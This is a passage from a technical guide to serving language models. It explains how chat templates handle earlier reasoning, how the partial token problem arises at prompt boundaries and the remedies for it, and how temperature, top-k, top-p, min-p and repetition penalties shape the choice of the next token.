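Both routes use the same template file, so this procedure can miss a mistake in the file. It also can't reveal what a developer's own service does outside the template, such as Moonshot AI's renaming of old IDs. *The Benchmark Gap*, by the hosting company Fireworks AI, therefore recommends comparing the published template with the output of the developer's service before deploying a model. It also recommends testing tool calls over several turns, where it finds that most failures appear.

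Fireworks AI gives an example involving Kimi K2.5. Some applications send back the whole conversation with an empty value in the field for the assistant's earlier reasoning. The chat template turned that value into the word "none" and put it in the prompt. Users saw replies that mentioned "none" for no apparent reason, and tool calls became less reliable. Fireworks AI now removes empty reasoning fields before it builds the prompt.

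### Keeping or dropping earlier reasoning

Templates also differ in how they handle non-empty reasoning. By default, one template file on Hugging Face keeps only the reasoning that came after the latest user message. This saves space and suits a model trained that way, but it removes information needed by a model trained to build on its earlier reasoning.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, sets out the difference formally. Let H_t be the conversation history at step t, r_t the model's reasoning, a_t its tool call and o_t the tool's result. If ⊕ means adding to the end of the history, then the next history with reasoning kept is

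H_(t+1) = H_t ⊕ assistant(r_t, a_t) ⊕ tool(o_t)

and with reasoning dropped it is

H_(t+1) = H_t ⊕ assistant(a_t) ⊕ tool(o_t)

In the second case, the model can read what it did but not why, so it has to work out its plan again at every step.

MiniMax (2025) published scores for M2 under both conditions. Keeping the reasoning raised the score from 64 to 87 on Tau², a test of tool use in conversation, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model repairs real software, it raised the score only 2.2 points, from 67.2 to 69.4. The later technical report counts software engineering among the tasks that benefit most, but these figures don't support that claim.

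In many of these cases, the application discards the reasoning before the template is applied. MiniMax blames OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format, which has no way to send reasoning back with the next request. Hugging Face's chat application had a similar fault. The change recorded in SemanticDiff's *Preserve reasoning and replay tool history across turns* makes the application keep the reasoning between tool calls, because Kimi K2 and K3 get worse without it. It also omits the content field when it is empty, since some servers reject a tool call that has empty text beside it.

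Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes this problem in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the change also cleared reasoning on every later turn. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

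Templates keep changing after a model's release. A revision list for Gemma 4 on a Palo Alto Networks site shows fixes on 28 April, 18 May and 12 July 2026 for tool calls, images in tool results and unbalanced turn markers, among other things. Two servers that downloaded the same weights a few months apart can therefore format the same conversation differently.

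## Where the prompt ends: the partial token problem

Even with the right tokenizer files and chat template, predictions can go wrong where the prompt ends and the model's own text begins. The server encodes the prompt before the model writes anything, so a token always ends where the prompt does. If the natural continuation would have shared a token with the last characters of the prompt, the model becomes much less likely to write it. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the partial token problem. Other researchers call it the prompt boundary problem or tokenization bias.

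### Splits that never occur in training

The toy tokenizer encodes "hug" as a single token, 9. Suppose a prompt ends in "hu", which the tokenizer splits into "h" and "u", tokens 2 and 6. To complete "hug", the model has to generate "g", token 1. The sequence 2, 6, 1 spells "hug", but the tokenizer never produces it, so the model never received it in training.

In general, the problem can arise whenever

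encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) ≠ encode(prompt + continuation)

where the plus sign joins two texts or two token sequences. Training uses only the right-hand side, because the tokenizer encodes each training text as a whole. Under the definition that Xu and colleagues use, a prompt has the problem if the model also gives the two sequences different probabilities.

Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, call a token sequence T valid if turning it into text and encoding that text again gives back the same sequence:

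encode(decode(T)) = T

The single token 9 is valid, and 2, 6, 1 is not.

A model that has learned its tokenizer well should give "g" a low probability here. In training, "hug" always appeared as token 9, so the letter after tokens 2 and 6 is almost certainly not "g".

Phan and colleagues give an exact example of this, using an artificial language of two letters in which one A follows another with probability 1 − α. The tokenizer has three tokens, "A", "B" and "AA", and merges two As whenever it can, so the token "A" never comes before another A. After that token, a perfect model therefore gives A a probability of 0, although the true probability is 1 − α. After "AA", its prediction is correct.

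The error arises when software encodes an unfinished piece of text as if a token ended where the text stops. The model hasn't learned anything false, and if it writes a text from the beginning, its letters follow the true probabilities.

Real models never give a token a probability of exactly 0, but they can come close. Xu and colleagues tested the phrase "natural language processing" on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The tokenizer normally encodes " processing" as one token. If the prompt stops at "processin", the tokenizer produces " process" and "in", and the model has to add "g". The whole phrase has a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ when " processing" is one token and 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ when it is split into these three, about 30 million times lower.

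That gap has two parts. The first is a factor of about 58,000. After " natural language", the model gives " processing" a probability of 0.788, but gives " process" followed by "in" only 1.35 × 10⁻⁵. The rest comes from the final "g", which gets a probability of 0.002 when it should be close to 1. Only this second part affects a reply, since the user has already typed "processin", but it means the model would add the "g" only about once in 500 samples.

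Hayase and colleagues give a similar example for OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The probability of "ld" after "Hello wor" is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3 × 10⁻² for " world" after "Hello" alone. Removing the letters "wor" makes "world" about 60 times more likely, even though those letters point to it. With greedy decoding, the model continues "Hello wor" with "l" and then a comma.

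### Why a prompt shouldn't end with a space

Developers often hear that they should never end a prompt with a space. The advice follows from pretokenization, which normally attaches a space to the word after it. GPT-2's vocabulary has one token for " one" and another for "one", and ordinary sentences nearly always use the first. If the prompt ends with a space, that space becomes a separate token. The model would then have to follow it with "one", and the tokenizer doesn't produce that sequence.

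*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the one-eyed man is king." When the prompt stopped after "blind, the", GPT-2 gave " one" a probability of 0.98 and completed the proverb. Adding a space to the end of the prompt reduced the probability of "one" to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the model began a sentence about the ills of the world.

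The rule depends on how the tokenizer treats the text that comes next. In the gpt-oss reply "2 + 2 = 4.", the spaces before the second "2" and the "4" are separate tokens, because that tokenizer doesn't attach spaces to digits. With that tokenizer, a trailing space in the prompt is harmless if a number follows.

Punctuation can cause the same trouble. Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023), in *The Art of Prompt Design*, asked StableLM, a small model, to continue a web link that stopped at "http:". It wrote a space and then the two slashes, which made the link invalid. The tokenizer has a single token for "://", so a colon on its own suggests that no slashes follow. When the prompt stopped at "http", without the colon, the model wrote a valid link.

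Even that prompt was biased, because "https" is also a single token, so the model is less likely to add an "s" after the token "http". In five random samples, it never wrote "https". Lundberg and Ribeiro found that about 70 per cent of StableLM's 10,000 most common tokens begin a longer token, so a prompt that ends with one of them has at least a slight bias.

The problem is harder to notice in code indentation. Many tokenizers encode a run of spaces as one token. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python prompt that ends partway through the indentation of a new line. The model has difficulty adding the remaining spaces because in training it received the whole run as a single token.

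### How often tokens cross word boundaries

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether people would run into the problem even when their prompts ended with a complete word. They split Chinese and German Wikipedia entries into words, dividing German compounds into their parts, and counted how many word boundaries fell inside a token. For code, they counted how often a token continued past a punctuation mark. The table gives the percentages for some of the tokenizers they tested.

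| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 19.96 | 6.51 | 68.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.43 | 4.38 | 63.55 |
| Llama 3 | 24.50 | 37.84 | 68.08 |
| Hunyuan | 24.92 | 37.20 | 66.28 |
| Gemma | 14.12 | 3.40 | 25.11 |

In Chinese, 是 ("is") and 一个 ("a") are separate words, but 是一个 can be one token. The German compound "Eigelb" (egg yolk) consists of "Ei" and "gelb", yet a tokenizer may split it into " E", "igel" and "b". In Python, "):" is often a single token, so a prompt that stops after the closing bracket ends partway through that token.

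A larger Chinese vocabulary doesn't necessarily help. Hunyuan's tokenizer has 45,131 Chinese tokens and Llama 3's has 4,301, but their rates are almost the same. These rates are for running text, and the study didn't count how many real prompts end at such a boundary.

### A test of simple repetition

To measure the damage, Xu and colleagues gave models a task with only one right answer. The prompt contains a sentence, an instruction to repeat it, and the beginning of the repetition. The repetition stops either after a complete word that ends inside a token (the word-aligned version) or at the start of that token (the token-aligned version). The model continues with greedy decoding, and its answer counts as correct if it completes the token's text.

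Qwen3-32B got these percentages right:

| | Token-aligned | Word-aligned | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.92 | 15.36 | 78.56 |
| German | 89.45 | 16.43 | 73.02 |
| Code | 88.48 | 5.05 | 83.43 |

The model did far worse with the word-aligned prompts, even though they contain more of the answer. The other models showed the same pattern, losing between 61 and 96 points. Gemma's tokenizer crosses far fewer boundaries in code than the others, which makes the problem rarer but not milder. Gemma 3 4B got only 3.95 per cent of the affected code prompts right.

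Some of the failures are less serious than one would think from the scores. In one Chinese example, the prompt stopped after "It is", and Qwen3-32B left out the word for "a" before "archipelago", but the sentence still made sense. In a German example, the prompt stopped after "Stein" (stone), and the model wrote "platten" (slabs) where the original had "stufen" (steps). The result is fluent German, but it has a different meaning. Small errors matter more in code, where one missing underscore or bracket can stop a program from running.

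The loss also occurs in tasks other than repetition. In a second experiment, the models translated from English or completed code from a description, again with part of the answer supplied. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 50.95 to 15.97 per cent in Chinese, from 55.57 to 15.41 in German and from 71.02 to 5.20 in code. The token-aligned scores are lower than in the repetition experiment because several continuations can be right and the test accepts only one.

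Within each model family that Xu and colleagues tested at several sizes, the larger models lost at least as much accuracy as the smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly. Hayase and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence for this. In their measurements, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 put less probability on next tokens that would make the sequence invalid than the 1-billion-parameter version did.

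Chat models' tolerance of oddly split input doesn't help here, because the model has to finish the split itself.

### Backing off from the end of the prompt

Lundberg and Ribeiro proposed a remedy called token healing, which has three steps:

1. Encode the prompt and remove its last token.
2. Let the model choose the next token, but allow only tokens whose text begins with the removed text.
3. Continue generating as usual.

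For the link that stopped at "http:", token healing removes the colon. StableLM has 34 tokens that begin with a colon, including "://", which the model can now generate. Token healing also removes a trailing space, so the model can generate a word that includes its own space. With token healing, four of ten samples from the prompt that ended in "http" produced links with "https".

Removing one token is not always enough. If the prompt is "hu", token healing removes "u" and keeps "h". The allowed tokens are then "u", "ug" and "un". The model can't choose the token "hug", because the "h" would have to be removed as well. "h" followed by "ug" is another sequence that never appeared in training, so the model will probably write "hun" instead.

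Vieira and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 where token healing fails. The tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l", but the most likely allowed token after " wor" is "l" again, so the model still goes on to write "worlwide".

Token healing also fails if the right token is shorter than the one it removed. Phan and colleagues give the example of "yummy", which their tokenizer splits into "yum" and "my". The text might continue as "yummyum", with the valid encoding "yum", "m", "yum". Token healing can't find this because it accepts only tokens that begin with "my". The same failure can occur with German compounds. If " Ei" is a single token, token healing removes it and accepts only tokens that begin with " Ei", which rules out " E", the first token of "Eigelb".

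Athiwaratkun and colleagues developed a more general method, token alignment, which removes several tokens. At each step, it allows only tokens that begin with the removed text still to be reproduced, or that match the start of that text. It then subtracts the chosen token's characters from the remaining text and repeats until the model has reproduced all of it. The extra filtering took an average of 3 to 7 milliseconds.

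The tests of token alignment used programming problems in which the prompt included part of the solution and stopped in the middle of a word. StarCoder, a code model, solved 30.25 per cent of the Python problems without token alignment and 56.58 per cent with it. When the prompt was cut back to the last whole word, the model solved 53.40 per cent without token alignment. Token alignment did not consistently worsen results on prompts that already ended at a suitable point, so a server can apply it without checking whether a prompt needs it.

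Token alignment is still an approximation, because it filters one token at a time. A short token may be likely on its own even though the rest of the removed text is very unlikely to follow it. If the model generates that token, it has to produce the rest in unusual pieces. Removing more tokens creates more chances for this to happen.

### Conditioning on text instead of tokens

An exact method starts from a different question. Of all the texts the model could write from nothing, which ones begin with the characters of this prompt, and how do they continue? In symbols,

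P(continuation | prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + continuation) / P(text begins with prompt)

Vieira and colleagues describe the most direct way to sample from this distribution. The model writes complete texts from scratch, and the software discards them until one begins with the prompt. This method samples correctly but is far too slow to be practical.

They replace it with what they call a covering, the set of all token sequences that spell out the prompt and in which only the last token may run past the prompt's end. The probabilities of these sequences add up to the probability that a text begins with the prompt. The software draws one sequence in proportion to its probability, and the model continues from there as usual.

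For "Hello, worl", GPT-2's covering has 36,608 sequences. The one that ends in " world" has 98.2 per cent of the total probability, so the model will almost certainly write the "d". Because the covering can grow exponentially with prompt length, Vieira and colleagues keep only the most probable groups of sequences at each step. In their tests, keeping more than about eight groups barely improved accuracy.

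Phan and colleagues shrink the covering by keeping only valid sequences. Any piece of text has just one valid encoding, so once the software has chosen where in the prompt the last token starts, it can encode everything before that point in only one way. It tries each starting point, collects the tokens that begin with the rest of the prompt, and discards any that make the sequence invalid.

ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, arranges the valid sequences in a tree. The tree is quick to build because a BPE sequence is valid if every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is valid. In a long prompt, all the sequences share the same beginning, and the tree branches only over the last few tokens.

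The toy tokenizer gives a small example. For the prompt "hu", the tree has three complete paths. Suppose that the model gives "hug" a probability of 0.2 and "h" a probability of 0.01 at the start of the text, and that after "h" it gives "un" 0.3 and "u" 0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

| Path | Text so far | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hug" | hug | 0.2 | 98.0% |
| "h", "un" | hun | 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 | 1.5% |
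| "h", "u" | hu | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.5% |

The path "h", "ug" is missing because it is invalid. ByteSampler samples one of the three paths in proportion to its share, so the reply almost always begins by completing "hug". With the same probabilities, token healing would start from "h" and produce "hun" about three times out of four.

After this single correction, the model generates whole tokens as usual. ByteSampler can also repeat the procedure for every byte of the reply. This is much slower but useful for combining models with different tokenizers.

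### Results and costs

Xu and colleagues tried token healing and ByteSampler on the word-aligned prompts from the repetition test. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, where an extra forward pass means one more run of the model than normal generation needs:

| | Token healing: accuracy | Token healing: extra passes | ByteSampler: accuracy | ByteSampler: extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 99.08% | 0 | 100% | 0.65 |
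| German | 83.16% | 0 | 100% | 1.17 |
| Code | 94.09% | 0 | 100% | 1.12 |

In Chinese and code, token healing did better than the token-aligned prompts because it also forces the reply to match the characters already typed. In German it did worse, possibly because compounds so often need a token shorter than the one it removes. ByteSampler's perfect scores show that it removes the distortion at the boundary, but the task was very easy, so they provide little evidence about the quality of a long reply.

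In a harder test, Hayase and colleagues cut off ordinary documents at random points and had small models predict the next character.

| Method | English, OLMo 2 1B | Chinese, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Back off 1 token | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Back off 2 tokens | 76.3% | 49.6% |
| Back off 4 tokens | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

Backing off a single token gives most of the gain in English. Backing off four tokens instead of two made the results slightly worse, probably because the model rebuilt the end of the prompt in unusual pieces.

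The benefit also appears in longer output. Hayase and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model programming problems with a random part of the solution already written. The model solved 56.5 per cent of them with no remedy, between 71.6 and 74.1 per cent with backing off, and 82.4 per cent with ByteSampler.

Correcting the boundary adds almost no time. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.85 seconds to write 512 bytes normally and 2.84 seconds with ByteSampler's correction at the end of the prompt. Generating the whole reply byte by byte took 13.7 seconds.

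ByteSampler ignores invalid sequences, although real models give them some probability. Vieira and colleagues argue that this probability isn't negligible, and their method counts it. Hayase and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 short extracts with a small Llama 3 model. They found no measurable difference in how well the methods predicted the next byte, as long as the method of Vieira and colleagues kept at least three groups of sequences. ByteSampler was several times faster. For ordinary text, speed and compatibility matter more than whether a method counts invalid sequences.

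ByteSampler works with the tokenizers of gpt-oss, Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, among others, but Hayase and colleagues list Gemma 1 to 3 and Kimi K2 as unsupported. All these remedies also need access to the model's probabilities for every token. The *Token healing* documentation for Guidance, a library that controls model output, says the feature works only with models run through llama.cpp or Transformers. Someone who uses a model through a company's hosted service usually has to change the prompt instead.

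### Which deployments are exposed

Ordinary chat mostly avoids the partial token problem because the chat template puts special tokens between the user's message and the reply, and no token can extend across them. A user can therefore end a message with a space or half a word without causing it.

English text completion is also mostly safe if the prompt ends with a whole word and no space, since the next word's token starts with the space. It is less safe with tokenizers that have multi-word tokens, such as the one in Liu and colleagues' *SuperBPE*. If "by the way" is a single token, a prompt that ends in "by the" has the same problem as a Chinese prompt that ends in 是.

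Code completion is the common use most exposed to this problem, because an editor requests suggestions while the programmer is still typing. Sweep's *Teaching LLMs to spell with token healing* describes an autocomplete tool that continued "Nod" with a colon when the programmer wanted "Node", which Sweep fixed by adopting token healing. The company behind the code editor Cursor set the problem as a public puzzle in *Character Prefix Conditioning*, where Jacob asked readers for an efficient algorithm that samples tokens to match the characters a user has typed.

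Some code models avoid the problem through their prompt format. They are trained to fill a gap between the code before the cursor and the code after it. In the most common layout, the prompt gives the code before the gap, then the code after it, and then a special token that marks where the model starts writing the middle. That token separates the unfinished word from the reply, much as a chat template does. This layout works only if the model was trained on it.

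Another layout puts the code that precedes the gap at the end of the prompt, so the model continues directly from it. Phan and colleagues suspected that this layout is closer to ordinary text and should work better once the boundary problem is corrected. With CodeLlama 7B, their exact method raised the share of solved problems in this layout by about 18 percentage points. With the method applied and ten attempts per problem, this layout did slightly better than the common one.

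Prefilling an answer brings the partial token problem back into chat, because the model continues from ordinary text instead of a special token. A prefill that ends in a space, an opening quotation mark or half of a common punctuation pair can distort what follows. The repetition test is the closest available evidence because it also supplies part of the answer, but Xu and colleagues didn't test prefilling through a chat template.

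Constrained output is vulnerable for a similar reason. A program may write the fixed parts of a form or a JSON object and have the model fill in only the values. Each switch from the program to the model creates a new boundary. In one of Lundberg and Ribeiro's examples, the text contained a quoted phrase in brackets and then opened a second bracket. The model left out the quotation marks the second time because the tokenizer has a single token for the bracket and quotation mark.

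Developers can check a prefill or other fixed text by encoding it with the model's own tokenizer, first alone and then with a likely continuation attached. If the second list of token IDs doesn't begin with the first, the boundary falls inside a token. Moving a space or punctuation mark from the supplied text to the model's output often fixes this.

Changes to training might reduce the problem. DeepSeek's developers randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks while training DeepSeek-V3, so that the model would also learn the separate pieces. They published no experiment that isolates the effect. Lundberg and Ribeiro expect such training to make models more robust but not to remove the bias, because the standard split remains the most common. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping the standard tokenizer in training and correcting the boundary when the model runs.

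## How temperature, top-k, top-p and penalties pick the next token

Sampling settings control how the serving stack chooses a token from the model's logits. An example with four tokens is enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a text begins "For lunch I had" and the whole vocabulary is " soup", " rice", " eggs" and " cake", with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

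### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

Greedy decoding takes the token with the largest logit:

next token = argmax_i z_i

Here that is always " soup". This method works well for a question with one right answer. *CTRL* (2019), a paper on an early language model, uses the capital of Australia as an example. A well-trained model ranks Canberra first but still gives some probability to Melbourne and Sydney, so drawing at random can only make the answer worse.

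In longer text, greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can get stuck repeating a phrase. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that each time GPT-2 repeats a phrase, another repetition becomes more probable, so greedy decoding keeps choosing it.

To sample a token, the software can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point. " soup" covers 0 to 0.644, " rice" covers 0.644 to 0.881, " eggs" covers 0.881 to 0.968, and " cake" covers the rest. A random number of 0.75 therefore gives " rice".

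Temperature changes the length of these stretches. The technique is older than language models, and researchers usually trace it to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " soup" | 2 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
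| " rice" | 1 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| " eggs" | 0 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| " cake" | −1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

With the same random number, 0.75, the reply continues with " soup" at temperature 0.5, " rice" at 1 and " eggs" at 2.

The ratio between two tokens depends only on the gap between their logits and on the temperature:

p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)

The logit for the token " soup" is one higher than the logit for " rice", so " soup" is 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times as likely at 1 and 1.6 times as likely at 2. The ranking stays the same at every temperature.

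The formula divides by the temperature T, so T can't be 0, but as T approaches 0 the top token's probability approaches 1. Software therefore uses greedy decoding when the temperature is set to 0. vLLM does this for any temperature below 0.00001.

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

The next group of settings removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Each setting changes those tokens' probabilities to 0, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again.

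Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, only " soup" and " rice" remain, and at temperature 1 their probabilities rise to 0.731 and 0.269. Most papers credit this rule to Fan and colleagues in 2018, although *LZ Penalty* (2025) cites a use of it from 2016.

Top-k's weakness is that k stays fixed while the number of sensible continuations varies. Holtzman and colleagues point out that dozens or hundreds of words may fit in one place and only one or two in another. A small k makes text bland where many words fit, while a large k lets in unsuitable tokens where few do, and the rescaling makes those tokens more likely than they were before.

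They proposed top-p, also called nucleus sampling, as the remedy. It keeps the smallest set of tokens S whose probabilities add up to at least p:

Σ p_i ≥ p, for i in S

For top-p, the software adds up token probabilities from most to least probable until the total reaches p, then drops the remaining tokens. With p = 0.9 at temperature 1, " soup" and " rice" add up to only 0.881, so the software also keeps " eggs" and drops only " cake". At temperature 0.5, the first two tokens are enough. At temperature 2, the first three add up to only 0.898, so the software keeps all four.

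Min-p compares each token with the most probable one. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced it as a rule of its own, although an earlier decoding method contained a similar test. For a chosen fraction m, it keeps token i if

p_i ≥ m × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the top token. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1 for most purposes. With m = 0.1 at temperature 1, the threshold is 0.064, so " eggs" stays and " cake" goes.

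If min-p runs after temperature, the ratio formula gives the same rule in terms of logits:

z_max − z_i ≤ T × ln(1/m)

With m = 0.1, a token is kept if its logit is within 1.15 of the highest logit at temperature 0.5, within 2.3 at temperature 1 and within 4.6 at temperature 2.

The table gives the number of tokens each rule keeps when it runs after temperature.

| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
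|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Top-p and min-p agree here, but their results differ when the model is confident and the temperature is high. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word after a phrase that says a rainbow results from "refraction, reflection and dispersion of". At temperature 1, the model gave "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent. Temperature 3 reduced this to 34.4 per cent and spread the rest over many other tokens. Top-p had to keep many of those tokens to reach its total, which left "light" at 38.2 per cent. Min-p kept only "light", at 80.9 per cent, and "sunlight", at 19.1 per cent.

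Many words could come next in the other example, a sentence from a fantasy story about a battle, and both rules kept a range of them.

### Why software cuts the tail

At any point in a text, many tokens in the vocabulary make no sense as the next token. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that the softmax still gives each of them some probability, because an exponential is never zero. Holtzman and colleagues call these tokens the unreliable tail. There are tens of thousands of them, and although each has a low probability, together they come up too often.

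Small chances add up over a long answer. If each token has a probability ε of coming from the bad part of the tail, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains at least one such token is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

| Length of answer | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 tokens | 99.3% | 39.3% |

To keep the risk below 1 per cent for 1,000 tokens, ε has to be about 1 in 100,000. The formula assumes the same risk at every step, but in real text the risk varies with the model's confidence. The total risk still grows with length in much the same way.

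A single bad token can also spoil the text that follows. Holtzman and colleagues found that a model assigned lower probability to text sampled from its full distribution than to human writing. They attribute this to unlikely tokens, which create a context from which the model has difficulty recovering.

High temperatures give unlikely tokens a much larger share of the total probability. If there is one good token and 10,000 bad ones, each 16 logits below it, the bad tokens have a combined probability of about 0.1 per cent at temperature 1. This rises to 19 per cent at 1.5 and 77 per cent at 2, though each bad token remains unlikely on its own.

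A cut-off also has a theoretical justification. If a model can overestimate a token's probability by no more than a certain amount, any token it rates above that amount must have a true probability above zero. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that rules which discard tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee this for every token they keep. The simplest such rule is ε-sampling, which keeps only tokens whose probability exceeds a fixed value, as defined in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026).

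The guarantee doesn't cover the tokens that the rule discards, and some of those are good. " cake" is a sensible end to "For lunch I had", and at temperature 1 it should appear about 3 times in 100, but with a top-p of 0.9 it never appears. Losing such tokens does no harm when a user asks for the capital of Australia, but when a user asks for a hundred short stories or a list of names, the same cut removes the rarer choices every time.

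### The order of operations

Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* warns that samplers can run one after another and that their order affects the final distribution. The four tokens show how. With a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9, the result depends on which comes first:

| Token | Temperature, then top-p | Top-p, then temperature |
|---|---|---|
| " soup" | 0.455 | 0.506 |
| " rice" | 0.276 | 0.307 |
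| " eggs" | 0.167 | 0.186 |
| " cake" | 0.102 | 0 |

In the second column, top-p is applied to the probabilities at temperature 1, where three tokens are enough to reach its threshold, and temperature then makes the probabilities of those three more even. Given the same request, a server that applies temperature first would write " cake" in about a tenth of its replies, while one that applies top-p first would never write it.

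Widely used programs do differ on this. The order for llama.cpp comes from Debian's *llama-server*, a manual page for its server program.

| Program | Default order |
|---|---|
| vLLM | Permitted tokens, banned words, logit bias, penalties, temperature, min-p, top-k and top-p |
| llama.cpp | Penalties, top-k, top-p, min-p, temperature |

llama.cpp's list also contains four rarer samplers, all off by default. An operator can rearrange the samplers with the `--samplers` option. According to Nguyen and colleagues, min-p runs after temperature in Hugging Face's Transformers, as in vLLM.

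At temperature 1, the order of temperature and top-p makes no difference, and below 1 the effect is usually small. At temperature 0.5, running top-p first keeps " eggs", but with a probability of only 0.016. Above 1 the difference grows quickly, so a recommended pair such as temperature 1.5 and top-p 0.95 is incomplete without the name of the program, because the order depends on the program.

The order in which the filters run also affects which tokens remain. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, a top-p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.1 leave three tokens in llama.cpp but two in vLLM. llama.cpp runs top-p first, which keeps three tokens, and min-p then removes none of them. vLLM runs min-p first, which also keeps three. Their rescaled probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The first two add up to 0.910, which is above the top-p threshold, so top-p removes the third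 token, " eggs".

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, argue that temperature has two effects when it comes before the cut. It evens out the odds among plausible tokens, which is what users want from it, and it lets in noise from the tail. They would like temperature to do only the first. Their own rule works on the sorted logits l_1, l_2 and so on, and cuts after the position i with the largest value of

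w_i = (l_i − l_(i+1)) / (l_1 − l_V) × 1/i

where l_V is the lowest logit. Temperature divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the cut stays in the same place. The rule looks for a sudden drop, and the lunch example has none, since its logits fall in equal steps. There it would keep only " soup", even with the fallback that Ding and colleagues add for flat distributions.

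llama.cpp's default order separates the two effects with ordinary top-p and min-p, because both make their cut before temperature has touched the logits. The cost is that a user who raises the temperature to get more unusual words gets a more even mix of the same candidates and no new ones.

Sampling settings may be active even when a user hasn't set them. By default, llama.cpp's server uses a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05. To sample from the model's full distribution, a user has to set the temperature to 1 and turn off the filters by setting top-k to 0, top-p to 1 and min-p to 0.

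### Penalties for repetition

Penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. *CTRL* introduced the repetition penalty to get the reliability of greedy decoding without its repetitive loops. The penalty divides the logit of every token already generated by a number θ, and the paper recommends a value of about 1.2 with greedy decoding.

The original formula has a flaw. If " cake" has already appeared and θ is 1.3, its logit goes from −1 to −0.77, which raises its probability from 3.2 to 4.0 per cent. A user reported this to Hugging Face in 2019, and most programs now use a corrected version. For a token that has already appeared, it is

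z′ = z / θ if z ≥ 0, and z′ = z × θ if z < 0

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.1 to 1.3 as typical values for θ. It describes both branches as pushing the logit towards zero, but the second pushes it away from zero, which is why it makes the token less likely. If " soup" has already appeared and θ is 1.3, its logit falls from 2 to 1.54 and its probability from 64 to 53 per cent.

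The frequency and presence penalties, which OpenAI's interface offers, subtract instead of dividing:

z′ = z − α × count − β × (1 if the token has appeared, otherwise 0)

The frequency penalty α applies for every occurrence of a token, whereas the presence penalty β applies only once. If " soup" has appeared three times and both penalties are 0.5, its logit falls from 2 to 0, with 1.5 of the drop due to the frequency penalty and 0.5 to the presence penalty. Its probability drops to 20 per cent, the same as that of " eggs", and " rice" becomes the most likely token. Penalties can therefore change a greedy reply, unlike temperature and the filters.

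vLLM and llama.cpp apply penalties before temperature, so a low temperature strengthens the penalties that are subtracted from a token's logit. For example, a presence penalty of 1 divides a token's odds by 2.7 at temperature 1 and by 7.4 at temperature 0.5.

Programs also differ in which tokens they count as having appeared. llama.cpp counts the last 64 tokens by default. vLLM's repetition penalty counts tokens in both the prompt and the reply, so it can make the model less likely to reuse words from the user's question. In a long chat, it can also make the token that ended each earlier message less likely, which can make the reply run longer.

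### A penalty that depends on an arbitrary zero

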